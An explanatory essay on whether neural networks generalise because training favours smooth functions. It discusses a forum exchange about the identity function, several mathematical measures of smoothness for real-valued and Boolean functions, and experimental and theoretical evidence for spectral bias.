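# Smoothness as an explanation of what neural networks learn

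## The remark and the question behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. A large network can usually match those examples in a vast number of ways, which give different outputs for inputs outside the set. Yet trained networks are often right about such inputs. One common explanation is that training tends to arrive at simple functions, where "simple" means smooth, so that a small change in the input changes the output only a little. A short exchange on an AI forum raised a difficulty for this explanation. Some networks have trouble learning the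 function that returns its input unchanged, even though that function is very smooth.

### Networks and training

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. For example, a unit with two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, weights x and y, and constant z might output 1 when xa + yb + z is above zero, and 0 otherwise. With x = 1, y = 1 and z = −1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With z = −0.5 instead, it computes "or". The weights and constant determine the function, but many choices of them give the same function. Doubling all three numbers for "and" still gives "and", as do countless small adjustments.

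A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two bits, all except "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite. A commenter under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an explanatory forum post, went through all 16 and listed the conditions on x, y and z that produce each possible one. Stacking units in layers removes the limit, because later units can work on the outputs of earlier ones. For "exactly one input is 1", one unit computes "or", a second computes "not both", and a third computes the "and" of those results.

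In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer has a separate weight to every unit in the next. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and a first layer of 1,000 units, that makes 784,000 weights in the first layer alone, and nothing in the arrangement marks two pixels as neighbours. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, instead slides one small grid of weights, perhaps three by three, across the image and applies the same nine weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. If the layer responds to a pattern in one corner, it responds to that pattern everywhere, whereas a fully connected layer has to learn the response separately for each position.

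Training starts from random weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each replacing the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L(w) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes machine learning in general as a search through candidate models for one that does well on a training set. Gradient descent on a network fits this description, with every setting of the weights as a candidate. The loss has no term for any input outside the training examples.

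### Why fitting the data settles so little

*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* uses the example of a network that must label two-by-two-pixel images 0 or 1, where each pixel is black or white. There are 16 such images, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to label them all. If the training set contains 12 of the images, 16 labellings fit it perfectly, one for each way to label the remaining four, and only one of these labels all four correctly.

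Joar Skalse, who posts as logical lunatic and gives his position as doctoral scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, did the same count at a more realistic size in a comment in *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*. With 10 classes, 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, there are 10^60,000 possible labellings. A perfect score on the training set fixes 50,000 labels and leaves the other 10,000 free, so 10^10,000 labellings fit the training set perfectly. Nearly all of these get about a tenth of the test items right, which is no better than guessing. Some 10^2,364 of them, or about one in 10^7,636, get 90 per cent or more right.

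A learner that could express only a few functions would not have this problem, because one of those few would be unlikely to fit 50,000 examples by luck. Skalse argued that large networks are too expressive for this explanation, since they can represent all of those labellings, including the bad ones. Mingard, Valle Peréz and colleagues (2021), a group that includes Skalse, add that deep networks typically perform best when they are overparameterised, with many more parameters than data points. This goes against an old rule of thumb. The reasoning behind the rule, according to a commentary from Oxford Physics, is that most functions compatible with the training data are complex and generalise poorly, so a model that can express all of them should usually learn a bad one. Networks usually learn one that generalises well, so something other than the data must explain their success.

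This something is called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of a person who occasionally records their energy level over a couple of days, connects the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines at both ends. The lines are decent estimates between the points, and with dense enough data they become as accurate as one likes. Beyond the last point, the line may fall forever while real energy levels go up and down, and more data from within those days won't fix this. The preference for straight lines is an inductive bias that works well for interpolation (predicting between known points) and badly for extrapolation (predicting beyond them).

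The two are easy to tell apart with one input but not with thousands. Daniel Kokotajlo, a participant in the forum discussion, asked what "only interpolation" could mean in real problems. The distinction seemed to him at best fuzzy or a matter of degree.

### The exchange

The discussion took place under a post by Skalse, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* (2020). The brief post states the puzzle and directs readers to *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a summary of three papers that offer a candidate answer. The answer is based on a function's volume, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute that function. Skalse's summary in the comments was that functions that generalise well have large volumes, and that stochastic gradient descent finds functions with a probability roughly proportional to their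 volume. The research also indicates that large-volume functions are simple.

The follow-up summary, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, describes an ideal learner that chooses, from the functions consistent with the training data, the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. A commenter under Skalse's post objected that the relevant notion of simplicity is instead "more like smoothness", and that such a bias would "mainly make interpolation work well, not necessarily other prediction problems".

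The difference matters because a learner that favours short programs could pick up a rule from a few cases and apply it far from them, while a learner that favours smoothness fills in the gaps between those cases. The rule can reach that far because it takes no more code to write down for distant inputs than for near ones. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that weights hypotheses by program length, and Kokotajlo said he had never heard anyone accuse it of merely interpolating.

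Skalse answered that he was not sure he agreed, and said that Kolmogorov complexity was relevant. The commenter then explained that there are many measures of simplicity, and that something simple by one of them usually also has a short program. But something with a short program is not always simple by that measure. A file that shrinks a lot under ZIP compression has low Kolmogorov complexity, but some files with short descriptions do not shrink under ZIP at all. Smooth functions likewise have short descriptions, but so do many functions that are not smooth.

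Skalse agreed with this and gave a counterexample to the stronger claim that every function with a short program has a large volume. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has about as short a program as a function can have. But a fully connected network trained to reproduce binary numbers, using only odd ones, "will not robustly generalise to even numbers", he wrote. The same goes for training on even numbers and testing on odd ones, or training on one range of numbers and testing outside it. His explanation was that the pattern "the n'th input neuron is equal to the n'th output neuron" has no simple representation in such a network, so the identity function has a small volume despite its short program. He gave the function that recognises palindromes as another example. He added, "Note that the identity function is very smooth."

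Four-digit binary numbers illustrate the failure. Every odd number ends in 1, so a network whose last output is always 1 fits all the odd numbers without error, but it returns 0111 (seven) when the input is 0110 (six). Whether this is a failure of interpolation or of extrapolation depends on how the number is written. Six lies between five and seven as a quantity, but as a string of bits it lies outside the range of the training set, where the last bit was never 0.

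The commenter called the example clever and went on to the mathematics of the volume argument. Another participant suggested a general form for it: a network that passes its input forward once, layer by layer, may fail to learn procedures that take few words to describe but repeat the same step many times. Nobody in the thread worked out what the last sentence about smoothness implied. Skalse's comment also gives no measurements. It asserts from general understanding that the identity has a small volume and that networks fail on it as described, though others in the field share the view. Chris Mingard, the first author of the 2021 paper, later cited the exchange with approval in the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*. He wrote that if training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, this would explain well why networks struggle with identity functions. He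 expected simple functions of small volume to exist but to be rare.

### Whether the choice of measure matters

The dispute may be pointless if the measures mostly agree, and elsewhere in the thread Skalse came close to arguing this. Another commenter had complained that the research measured complexity for functions on finite sets, such as strings of bits, when most practical problems have continuous inputs. Skalse replied that most complexity measures give roughly similar values for the relative complexity of most objects, so a result that holds for several computable measures probably holds for the ideal measure too.

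The commenter replied that agreement can break down when translating a problem from one kind of space to another loses the distances. Smoothness depends on distances, while Kolmogorov complexity doesn't. Suppose you chop a bell curve into a trillion pieces and scatter them widely along the number line. By the standard measure of information, the scattered distribution is exactly as complex as the original, because that measure doesn't depend on how far apart things are. But if being approximately right counts for something, the scattered one is far more complex, because mistaking one piece for another can now produce an enormous error.

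Skalse's own example is also a reason not to assume that the measures of simplicity agree. He says the identity function is simple by program length and smoothness, but not by volume. The measures may still agree on "most objects", as he said, but researchers can use the exceptions to find out which measure tracks what training does, so a few are worth keeping as fixed test cases.

The first is the identity function, applied to single numbers, lists of numbers or strings of bits. Parity returns 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so changing any one bit changes the answer. On two bits, it is the "exactly one" function that a single unit cannot compute. Palindrome recognition returns 1 if a string of bits reads the same backwards as forwards, as 0110 does, and 0 otherwise. Modular addition adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed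 number, the way nine o'clock plus five hours gives two o'clock.

All four have very short programs, but they differ a great deal in smoothness and, as later experiments show, in how readily networks of various designs learn them. Skalse considered the question of "which complexity measure best describes the bias in neural networks" very relevant, and thought that the answer mattered for practical problems. Smoothness, program length and volume may each predict only part of what networks learn and how they treat new inputs.

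## What it means for a function to be smooth

Measuring smoothness requires choosing whether to use the largest change or the average one, whether a steady slope counts against smoothness or only bending does, and how to measure the distance between two inputs. Mathematicians have made these choices in several ways, and the resulting measures give opposite results even for functions as simple as palindrome recognition.

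### Functions of real numbers

The waves sin x and sin 10x both move between −1 and 1, but sin 10x goes up and down ten times as often.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It is the smallest L for which ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs, where the double bars denote vector length. It is 1 for sin x and 10 for sin 10x, which are the steepest slopes of the two waves. A single steep spot can make it large, even if no data fall there.

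Gradient energy is an average instead. A function with d inputs and k outputs has one first derivative for each pair of an output and an input, and these form a table called the Jacobian. The sum of the squares of its entries is its squared Frobenius norm, ‖∇f(x)‖²_F. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, average this over a data set D:

(1/|D|) Σ ‖∇f(x)‖²_F, with the sum running over the inputs x in D.

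With inputs spread evenly over a full cycle, this is 0.5 for sin x and 50 for sin 10x. The average over all possible inputs would be more natural, but nobody can compute it for a network with thousands of inputs. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) also estimates it from the training points.

Gradient energy is at most L² times the smaller of d and k, so a low Lipschitz constant guarantees low gradient energy. Low gradient energy does not guarantee a low Lipschitz constant, because a function can be flat at every training example and very steep in between. Dherin and colleagues also point out that a trained network's gradient energy on a data set can be computed exactly, whereas only loose upper bounds are available for its Lipschitz constant.

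Total curvature, ∫|f″(x)|dx, measures how much a function's slope changes. Over an interval of length 2π, it is 4 for sin x and 400 for sin 10x. A straight line has zero total curvature, however steep it is. The definition extends to functions with kinks by adding the sizes of the jumps in slope. For example, |x| has total curvature 2 because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

Curvature turns up in a theorem about network weights. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, studied networks with one input and a single hidden layer of unlimited size, made of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They asked how small the weights can be if the network is to compute a given f. Half the sum of squared weights, leaving out the added constants, can go as low as

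max( ∫|f″(x)|dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ),

where the second term adds the slopes at the far left and the far right. For the identity the curvature is 0 but the slopes add up to 2, so it costs 2. That is exactly the cost of |x|. The reason is easy to see: the network can build both from the same two units, one active for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, adding their outputs to get |x| and subtracting them to get x. So a straight line is free by curvature but not by the size of the weights.

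Another way to measure smoothness is to break a repeating function into waves of frequency 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Fourier coefficients give the amount of each wave, and the smoother the function, the faster they shrink as the frequency rises. A square wave that jumps between −1 and 1 has coefficients of size 4/(πk) at the odd frequencies k, or 1.27, 0.42, 0.25 and so on. A triangular wave of the same height has corners but no jumps, and its coefficients are 8/(π²k²), or 0.81, 0.09, 0.03 and so on. Gradient training tends to fit low frequencies first, which is called spectral bias.

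A Sobolev norm summarizes the decay in one number by giving higher frequencies more weight. For a function that averages zero, the squared norm is ½ Σ (1 + k²)^s a_k², where a_k is the amplitude of the wave of frequency k and s sets how steeply the weight rises with frequency. When s = 1, the squared norm equals the average squared value plus the average squared slope, which is 1 for sin x and 50.5 for sin 10x. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are. If it depends only on the distance between them, its norm has the same form but weights the frequencies differently. For the Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off with distance along a bell curve, the weight grows faster than any power of k.

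### Two other uses of the word

In most of mathematics, a function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order. The wave sin 1000x is smooth in this sense, although its slope reaches 1,000. The function |x| is not, because it has a corner, even though it never changes faster than its input. This definition doesn't help explain what networks learn, because a network's design determines whether it is smooth before training starts. A ReLU network computes straight pieces joined at kinks, so it isn't smooth unless all the pieces line up. A network whose units apply an infinitely differentiable function is smooth whatever it learns.

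Researchers also describe solutions as flat or sharp, which refers to the loss as a function of the weights. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. For example, a network with two weights that computes abx is the identity both when a = b = 1 and when a = 100 and b = 0.01. Adding 0.01 to b changes the output to 1.01x in the first case and 2x in the second. The second solution is therefore far sharper, even though both compute the same function and are equally smooth by any measure of that function's smoothness.

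Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, wanted a measure without this dependence. They follow a network's output along a straight line between two data points, fit a polynomial to it, and add up the degrees of its terms, each weighted by the size of its coefficient. They call the average over many such lines the effective degree. In one group of fine-tuned image classifiers, the gap between training and test accuracy was larger for models with a higher effective degree but smaller for sharper models. Still, the two kinds of measure are related in practice. Dherin and colleagues found that penalising steep regions of the loss during training also lowered gradient energy.

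### Functions of bits

The smallest possible change to a string of bits is to flip one bit. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs, and maximum sensitivity is the largest value at any input.

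Average sensitivity is also called total influence. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input, and the influences of all the bits sum to the average sensitivity. O'Donnell (2021) shows in his textbook that total influence is also a gradient energy. Here the bits and the output take the values −1 and 1, and the derivative with respect to a bit is half the difference between the output with that bit at 1 and with it at −1. The sum of the squared derivatives, averaged over all inputs, equals the total influence.

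The counterpart of Fourier analysis is a polynomial. In the same notation, every function of bits equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives the example of the majority of three bits:

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree of the function is the number of variables in its longest term, here 3. Short terms act like low frequencies and long terms like high ones. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) also uses this correspondence. A product of many bits changes sign when any of them flips, much as a high-frequency wave changes sign after a short distance. Total influence equals the sum, over all terms, of the squared coefficient times the number of variables in the term. For the majority of three, the single-variable terms contribute ¼ each and the three-variable term contributes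 3 × ¼, for a total of 1.5.

Noise stability measures the effect of randomly changing many input bits at once. Each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and is otherwise replaced with a coin flip, so at ρ = 0.9 each bit has a 5 per cent chance of flipping. The noise stability is the probability that the output stays the same minus the probability that it changes. It equals the sum of the polynomial's squared coefficients, each multiplied by ρ once for every variable in its term, so noise shrinks terms with more variables by a larger factor.

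The table applies these definitions to strings of ten bits. "Copied bit" is a function that returns one particular bit of its input, and "majority" returns 1 if the input has more 1s than 0s.

| Function of 10 bits | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Degree | Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Majority | 2.46 | 6 | 10 | 0.80 |
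| Parity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Palindrome recognition | 0.625 | 10 | 10 | 0.95 |

Parity is the roughest possible function by every column. Palindrome recognition is as sensitive as parity at some inputs, but its average sensitivity is low. A ten-bit palindrome is fixed by its first five bits, so 32 of the 1,024 strings are palindromes. Flipping any bit of a palindrome breaks the symmetry, so the sensitivity there is 10. Another 160 strings have exactly one mismatched pair, and flipping either bit of that pair produces a palindrome, so their sensitivity is 2. No single flip changes the output for the remaining 832 strings. The average is therefore (32 × 10 + 160 × 2)/1,024 = 0.625, which is lower than for a copied bit.

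For any even number of bits n, the average is 2n/2^(n/2) and the maximum is n. At 40 bits, the average is below one ten-thousandth while the maximum is 40. Palindrome recognition is therefore almost as smooth as a constant function by the average, but as rough as parity by the maximum. A constant function that always answers "no" is right on 31 out of every 32 ten-bit strings. The claim that networks favour smooth functions thus leads to opposite predictions about palindromes, depending on which measure is used. Noise stability doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it is also an average and palindromes are too rare to affect it much.

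Degree follows maximum sensitivity rather than average sensitivity. Majority, palindrome recognition and parity all have degree 10, although their average sensitivities differ greatly. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* mentions that sensitivity and degree are polynomially related, meaning that neither can be large while the other stays very small. This must refer to maximum sensitivity, because palindrome recognition on n bits has degree n while its average sensitivity shrinks towards zero as n grows.

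Average sensitivity can also be a poor guide to what a network learns. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study transformers, the networks behind current language models. They look at a function's whole sensitivity profile, which is the number of inputs at each level of sensitivity. They proved that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many inputs of low sensitivity. A function with too few inputs of sensitivity zero therefore has no volume. Parity has no volume, and neither does the function that copies one bit of its input, because flipping that bit changes the answer on every input. Majority has a higher average sensitivity than copying a bit, growing as the square root of the input length, yet most of its inputs have sensitivity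 zero, and transformers reliably learned it in the paper's experiments. The theorem applies only to inputs beyond some length and requires the output to clear a fixed margin, so it does not rule out a transformer that copies a bit from a ten-bit string.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) raises a separate objection to average sensitivity. In the language models it examines, every token (a word or piece of a word) has some influence on the output, so counting influential inputs does not capture the way in which these models are simple.

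### How smooth the identity is

Skalse calls the identity function very smooth. On single real numbers, it has slope 1 everywhere and no curvature, so its Lipschitz constant and gradient energy are both 1. Only its Fourier series can make it look rough. Repeating the function x on the interval from −π to π end to end produces a sawtooth that drops from π to −π at every join. The sawtooth's Fourier coefficients shrink only as 2/k, like those of a square wave. The repetition causes these drops, so reflecting the function at each end instead removes them and gives a triangular wave, whose coefficients shrink as 1/k².

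The identity function on vectors of d numbers still has Lipschitz constant 1, because it leaves all distances unchanged. Its Jacobian has d ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its gradient energy is d, or 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. By the inequality between the two measures, no function from d numbers to d numbers with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a higher gradient energy. Among functions that never stretch distances, the identity is therefore the least smooth by gradient energy, tied with rotations and reflections, which also don't shrink distances. Constant functions in this group have gradient energy 0, and those that ignore most of their input have low gradient energy.

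Skalse's example was about strings of bits, where slope and curvature have no direct meaning. Each output of the identity is a copied bit, which has sensitivity 1. O'Donnell proves the Poincaré inequality, which states that a function's total influence, which equals its average sensitivity, is at least its variance. A balanced function, which outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs, has variance 1 when outputs are written as −1 and 1, so its average sensitivity is at least 1. Only a copied bit or its opposite reaches this minimum, so each output of the identity is as smooth as a balanced function can be. It is still less smooth than a constant, which matters when one of the bits never varies in the training data.

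It is fair to call the identity function "very smooth" if smoothness means a lack of curvature, or if each output bit is compared with other balanced functions. The description is doubtful if smoothness is measured by gradient energy on long vectors.

### How the encoding changes the answer

All these scores depend on how the input and output are encoded. For example, the identity function on the whole numbers from 0 to 15 has slope 1 as a map from one real number to another. If the input is written as four bits and the output is a real number, the same function becomes 8b₁ + 4b₂ + 2b₃ + b₄. It is still linear, but flipping the first bit changes the output by 8, and the gradient energy is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. If the output is also written as four bits, each output bit has sensitivity 1.

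If the input is a real number and the output is in bits, the function becomes rough. The last bit is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, so it changes at every step, as fast as a function of whole numbers can. Between 7 and 8, written 0111 and 1000, all four output bits change.

A one-hot encoding represents each of the sixteen numbers as a list of sixteen entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else, so any two different numbers are √2 apart. The identity has Lipschitz constant 1, but so does every function that shuffles the sixteen numbers. Smoothness on these inputs therefore doesn't distinguish the identity from a random shuffle. Sensitivity doesn't help either, because flipping a single entry of a one-hot list produces an invalid input.

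Encoding can also make a rough function smooth. Consider addition on a twelve-hour clock with the hours numbered 0 to 11, where 6 + 5 gives 11 and 6 + 6 gives 0. If the hours are treated as ordinary numbers, the output drops by 11 when one input rises by 1. If the network instead receives and returns hours as positions on the clock face, the drop disappears, because moving one input by an hour always moves the output by an hour. The effective degree of Zhang and colleagues also depends on the encoding, because it requires points between two inputs. For text and other discrete data, those points exist only after one has chosen a continuous representation.

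This is the background to the forum commenter's objection that the research on volume loses the distances between inputs because it works with finite sets. One of the measures at issue, from *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), rates a function as simple if it gives the same output on nearly all inputs. The paper concludes that a single unit with random weights and no added constant is biased towards simplicity, because it often computes such functions.

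The commenter thought this showed very little. With four input bits, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four weights are positive, and then the unit outputs 1 for every input except 0000. If a separate coin flip decided the output for each of the 16 inputs, the chance of getting this exact function would be 1 in 65,536. The difference arises because each weight affects many inputs at once and in the same direction. Almost any method that treats its inputs as points in a space rather than unrelated items would show a bias of this sort, so this bias cannot explain what is special about networks. The commenter made a similar point about Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure based on compression.

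The table of ten-bit functions supports the objection for the entropy measure. Parity is the roughest function of bits and a copied bit is the smoothest balanced one, yet they get the same score because each outputs 1 on exactly half of all strings.

Skalse replied that nobody was claiming that discrete measures capture everything of interest, only that they are an informative proxy. He added that the researchers estimate probabilities by sampling, so they basically have to divide the possible functions into a finite number of kinds, and he asked for suggestions on how to avoid this. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the discrete measures still leave out distances, so a finding that networks favour low-entropy functions does not show whether those functions are smooth on the original inputs.

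## Evidence that neural networks favour smooth functions

Some of the evidence that neural networks favour smooth functions does take the distances between inputs into account. It comes from networks trained on waves, theorems about the smallest weights that fit a set of points, transformers trained on strings of bits, and measurements on image classifiers. Each of these uses a different measure of smoothness, so a network can favour functions that are smooth by one measure and still get the identity function wrong.

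### Low frequencies first

A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight moves only slightly. Its output is then almost a linear function of the weights, which makes training simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose that the output at a training input x is wrong. A step of gradient descent that corrects it also changes the output at every other input x′, by an amount proportional to

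K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. This K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how similar the network treats two inputs as being, and in a very wide network it hardly changes during training.

The values of K on n training examples form an n-by-n matrix H. With a squared-error loss, each training step of size η replaces the list of errors e with e − ηHe. Applying H to certain patterns of error, its eigenvectors, only rescales them, each by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Each step therefore multiplies such a pattern by 1 − ηλ. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^t of the pattern remains, roughly exp(−ηλt), so patterns with large eigenvalues shrink fastest.

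Slowly varying patterns have the large eigenvalues because correcting the output at one input also moves it in the same direction at neighbouring inputs. These corrections add up when the output is too low over a whole stretch of inputs, and mostly cancel when the error alternates between too high and too low over short distances.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives the eigenvalues for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvectors are then sine and cosine waves. For a wave that repeats k times around the circle, the eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k² if k is odd and at least 3, and to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)², which is close to 1/k², if k is even. A wave of twice the frequency therefore takes about four times as long to learn.

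Suppose the target is the sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14. The formula gives 17/225 = 0.0756 for the first and 197/38,025 = 0.00518 for the second, so the network should learn the slow wave about 14.6 times as fast as the other. In the table, one unit of time is how long the error in the slow wave takes to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

| Time | Error left at frequency 4 | Error left at frequency 14 |
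|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 85% |
| 2 | 1% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 45% |
| 15 | practically none | 9% |
| 30 | practically none | 0.9% |

A network that stops training at time 2 has learned nearly all of the slow wave and about a quarter of the fast one. If the fast wave is noise, stopping there gives better predictions than training to the end.

When Basri and colleagues trained a network on a sum of waves with these two frequencies, it fitted the slow one after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and the whole function after about 22,000. The network learned the slow wave first, as predicted, but the ratio of the two times was about 440 instead of 15, so this run doesn't support the exact rates. A more careful test does support them. The researchers trained networks on one frequency k at a time and counted the epochs until the error fell to 5 per cent of its original value. The predicted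 time grows as k². The measured time grew as k^1.94 in networks with one and five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 in a ten-layer network with shortcuts between layers. The deeper networks had only 256 units per layer, so the prediction seems to hold for networks much narrower than those for which the derivation is valid.

The slowdown in learning high frequencies grows with the number of dimensions. For inputs on the surface of an ordinary sphere, learning time grew with frequency raised to a measured exponent of about 3, and calculations for higher dimensions suggest that this exponent rises roughly in step with the dimension. With an exponent of 20, doubling a wave's frequency would make it about a million times slower to learn. These results assume that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which is never true of real data.

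Basri and colleagues also adapted an existing bound on the error for new inputs. For a target with waves of amplitude α_k, the error after long training is at most about

√( 2π Σ α_k² k² / n ).

The sum Σ α_k² k² is the target's gradient energy, up to a constant factor. If a wave's frequency doubles, keeping the bound the same takes four times as many examples. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares spectral bias to adding a penalty in which each squared amplitude is divided by its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalues are 1/k², this penalty is also Σ α_k² k².

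But a network can sometimes learn one wave and fail to learn a smoother one. If the hidden units have no added constant, the eigenvalues of all odd frequencies from 3 upwards are zero, so the network cannot represent those waves. It can learn cos 4θ but not the slower cos 3θ. Basri and colleagues gave a network of this kind 51 points from cos 3θ, fixed its first layer at random weights and trained the second. The network fitted every point by combining even frequencies, but its output was far from the target between them.

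### Experiments on waves and images

Before these formulas, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) made spectral bias well known with the experiments in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units on the sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network learned the waves from lowest frequency to highest, even when the fastest was ten times as strong as the slowest. Small random changes to a trained network's weights disrupted the fast waves much more than the slow ones, which suggests that a fast wave needs more precisely tuned weights and therefore takes up less of the space of possible weights.

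Their explanation does not require infinite width. To fit high frequencies, a network needs a large Lipschitz constant, which requires large weights, and weights grow only gradually during training. In the experiment, the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

A Fourier transform over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit requires too much computation, so Rahaman and colleagues tested images indirectly. They took two classes of digits, added a wave of known frequency to the correct labels, and measured the error against the original labels on other images. Low-frequency waves caused a lasting increase in error, while high-frequency waves hardly affected the lowest error reached during training, because the network learned the digits before it learned the wave.

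*Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) measured a network's output only along the direction in which the training images vary most. Fully connected and convolutional networks both learned low frequencies first, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. This is one direction out of hundreds, and the correct answers contain little high-frequency content along it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found the same order in VGG16, a deep convolutional network. They attributed it to the smoothness of the activation function, the fixed rule that each unit applies, and used this order to explain why networks generalise well on most real data but badly on parity. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the theory beyond networks with a single hidden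 layer.

Classifiers show the effect too. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) plots the boundary that a VGG network drew between classes over 10,000 epochs. Low-frequency variations in the boundary appeared early in training, and high-frequency ones appeared late.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021), the most informative of the later tests, measured modern networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It also found spectral bias. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A good classifier gives nearly constant answers around pictures of cats and around pictures of dogs but changes quickly elsewhere, so an average over all inputs would rate it as less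 smooth than a worse classifier. On ImageNet, the learned functions had higher frequencies for classes with more varied pictures.

### Rough along the data, smooth in space

Real data usually occupy a small, curved part of the space of possible inputs, which can make a rough function easy to learn. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The curve's distance from the centre is 1 + ½ sin(2πLz), where L is the number of petals and z runs from 0 to 1 around the curve. They trained networks on waves with frequencies from 20 to 200 along the curve. The networks learned the high frequencies more easily as the number of petals increased.

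The distance from the centre is a simple example of why. It rises and falls 20 times on the way around a flower with 20 petals, so it oscillates quickly as a function of z. It changes slowly as a function of position in the plane, however, and the network can fit this slower function because it receives the position as input.

The researchers also trained two copies of a network, with different random starting weights, to classify points on a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. Each point's label depended on whether a wave with frequency 200 was above or below 0.5 at that point. Both networks classified points on the curve almost perfectly, but they disagreed widely away from it.

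Spectral bias therefore concerns the network's function over the whole input space, and one cannot infer it from how fast the answers change between data points. This limits what the theory can predict for images or text, because nobody knows the shape of the data well enough to say which functions are smooth in the relevant sense.

### Small weights and total curvature

Savarese and colleagues' theorem relates weight size to total curvature in networks with one input and one hidden layer. Each unit contributes a·max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a kink and has slope aw on the other, so the slope changes by |aw| at the kink. The penalty on the unit's weights, ½(a² + w²), is at least |aw|, with equality when a and w are the same size. The constant b, which places the kink, is not penalised. The penalty on the whole network is therefore at least the sum of the sizes of its bends,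 which is the total curvature. The other term in the theorem, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|, sets a minimum penalty for functions that are steep but bend little.

Many training methods penalise large weights as well as errors. If the penalty is small, the ideal result is the function that fits the data at the lowest cost. Savarese and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring points with straight lines always achieves this minimum, provided that the lines beyond the first and last points have suitable slopes. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the result looks like this:

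```
y = 1       o
           / \
          /   \
         /     \
y = 0   o       o
       /         \
      /           \
x =     0   1   2
```

The slope changes once, from 1 to −1, so the total curvature is 2. A parabola through the same points has a total curvature of 4, even though it looks smoother, because its slope falls from 2 to −2 between the outer points. Minimising total curvature therefore favours one sharp corner over a gentle arc that has to be steeper at both ends.

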